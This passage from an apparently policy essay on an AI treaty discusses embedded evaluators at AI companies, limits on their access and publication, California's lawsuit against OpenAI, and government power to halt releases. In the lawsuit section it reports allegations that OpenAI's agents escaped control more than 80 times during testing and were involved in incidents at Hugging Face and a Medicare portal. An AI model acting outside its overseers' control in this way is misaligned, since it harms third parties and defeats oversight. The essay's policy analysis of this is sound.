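A closed list would not reduce competition among the leading companies, whose main rivals are each other, although some argue that protected companies would have less reason to race. A better design would impose duties on anyone who crossed a technical threshold, admit any newcomer that met those duties, and fund evaluators through a levy on the largest developers. Companies that started first would still have an advantage, but the treaty would not add a legal monopoly to it.

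### Inspectors inside the companies

The best reply is that a few companies are easier to inspect, sue and stop than many. Governments could put a resident team in each of five companies, but would have trouble finding teams for 50. Amodei's September proposal calls these teams *embedded evaluators*. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trains them. There is a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside large banks.

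Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, and the terms differ a great deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
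|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models and records; conversations mainly with approved staff | Selected models, documents and staff |
| Publication | No company veto on findings, but narrow redactions that METR may question publicly | Redaction of confidential material; staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or other proof | Nothing public about internal-only models |

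Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* provides the details of the Anthropic agreement, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, provides most of the OpenAI terms. OpenAI also asked METR to study its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and asked Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, to help its researchers find faults.

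In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the November agreements fall well short of that, partly because evaluators can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The blogger welcomes the pilots but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. For a treaty, that is the most serious omission, because a foreign government would want this information.

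Even the stronger arrangement has left the public with little to check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. A Chinese official would have little reason to extend that trust to an American non-profit that an American company had chosen.

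The choice of evaluator also raises doubts. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that people doing this work should have no other significant business with the developer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the companies also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make it harder to spot flaws that several companies share.

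Inspecting even a few companies can involve a lot of material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers later described the results as often wrong or overconfident. Better access alone will not fix the limits of testing either. Researchers who spoke to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said that tests often fail to predict how a system will behave outside them, especially when many agents work together.

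### Suing and stopping them

When there are only a few large companies, it is also obvious whom to sue. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and misled the public about its safety. OpenAI reported those cases itself, and the figure is not a count of confirmed attacks. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

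California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, OpenAI's two named entities would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of that size. An injunction, or an order to give up profits, could hurt the company far more. The case also shows that a well-known company with an address in San Francisco can be hard to investigate. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively and investigated its models' behaviour openly.

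Governments have had more success stopping releases. Examples include the American export control order against Anthropic and OpenAI's agreement to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory tests and for the government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Blocking a release would not have protected Hugging Face or the Medicare portal, because OpenAI was still testing. After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training of new models and largely resumed once they strengthened their safeguards. Each company decided for itself when it was safe to restart. A treaty could give that decision to the government supervising the company and have the embedded evaluators report directly to that government.
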